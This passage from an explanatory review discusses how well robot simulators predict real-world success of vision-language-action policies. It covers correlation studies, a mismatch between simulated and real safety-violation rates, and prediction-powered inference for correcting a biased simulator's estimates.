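All the simulators above got their high correlations in tests by their own designers. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators on a common set of nine tabletop tasks. It covers five policies, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The researchers changed the scene in four ways and calculated a separate correlation for each:

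| Simulator | New appearance | New layout | Reworded instructions | New objects | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | – | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

SIMPLER's average correlation of 0.40 is far below the 0.92 that Li and colleagues reported. This shows that the earlier result can't be assumed to hold elsewhere, but it doesn't contradict that result, because the robot, tasks and policies were all different and SIMPLER ran only seven of the nine tasks. Even within a single simulator, VLA-Arena, the correlation was almost perfect for reworded instructions but poor for new appearances.

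These correlations are uncertain because each comes from five policies, with five real runs per policy on each task. They also don't show which simulator best identifies the top policy. REALM and VLA-Arena both rank π₀.₅ first in all four columns, and it was first on the real robot in three of them, but always guessing π₀.₅ would have been just as accurate.

The study also found that training the policies on a few demonstrations per task in REALM made the simulated scores more predictive, raising the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and halving the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Some policies got worse at some tasks after this training, so higher scores alone don't explain the improvement. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulated results showed which changes hurt the policies most less accurately than they had with no training. The researchers suspect that the policies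 had started to memorise the simulated tasks and, for example, responded less to the wording of instructions.

A simulator that predicts success well on a task may still predict other measures badly. *MANIGUARD* (2026) compares three policies in four matched settings, with 30 runs each in simulation and on a real arm. The correlation was 0.91 for success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. The same dangerous behaviour appeared in both, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer. The simulator could therefore help engineers discover a hazard, but not estimate how often it would occur. This is a serious limitation for safety suites, because their cost limits depend on that frequency.

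### Correcting a biased simulator

A simulator with the wrong scores can still save real trials if engineers measure its error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. They test one policy in a large number of simulated set-ups, with different objects and starting positions. They also recreate a small random sample of set-ups in both the simulator and the real world. In its simplest form, the estimate of the policy's real success rate is

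estimate = (average simulated score) + (average of real score − simulated score in the paired set-ups)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated set-ups. Engineers then test it on another 40 set-ups, both in simulation and on the robot. It succeeds in 30 of them in simulation (75%) and 24 on the robot (60%). The robot's rate is 15 points lower, so the engineers subtract 15 points from the original 70% and estimate a 55% success rate on the robot.

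The real trials alone would have given an estimate of 60%, so the simulation is useful only if it makes the estimate more precise. That depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome in each set-up. If the robot failed in six set-ups where the simulation succeeded, and the two agreed in the other 34, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 5.8 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the real trials alone. If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, it would be about 10 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator.

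This requirement differs from the correlations above, which compare the average scores of several policies. A simulator can rank policies perfectly without predicting which set-ups a particular policy will fail in. The correction works even when only one policy is being evaluated.

Badithela and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that are valid even with few real trials and a poor simulator, provided that the set-ups are a random sample of the conditions that matter. In their experiments with two robot-arm policies, the method saved at least 20% to 25% of the real trials needed for a given precision. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The saving is modest, but engineers can get it without trusting the simulator, because the paired trials measure its error. If they move the robot to a different kind of workplace, they need new paired trials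 there.
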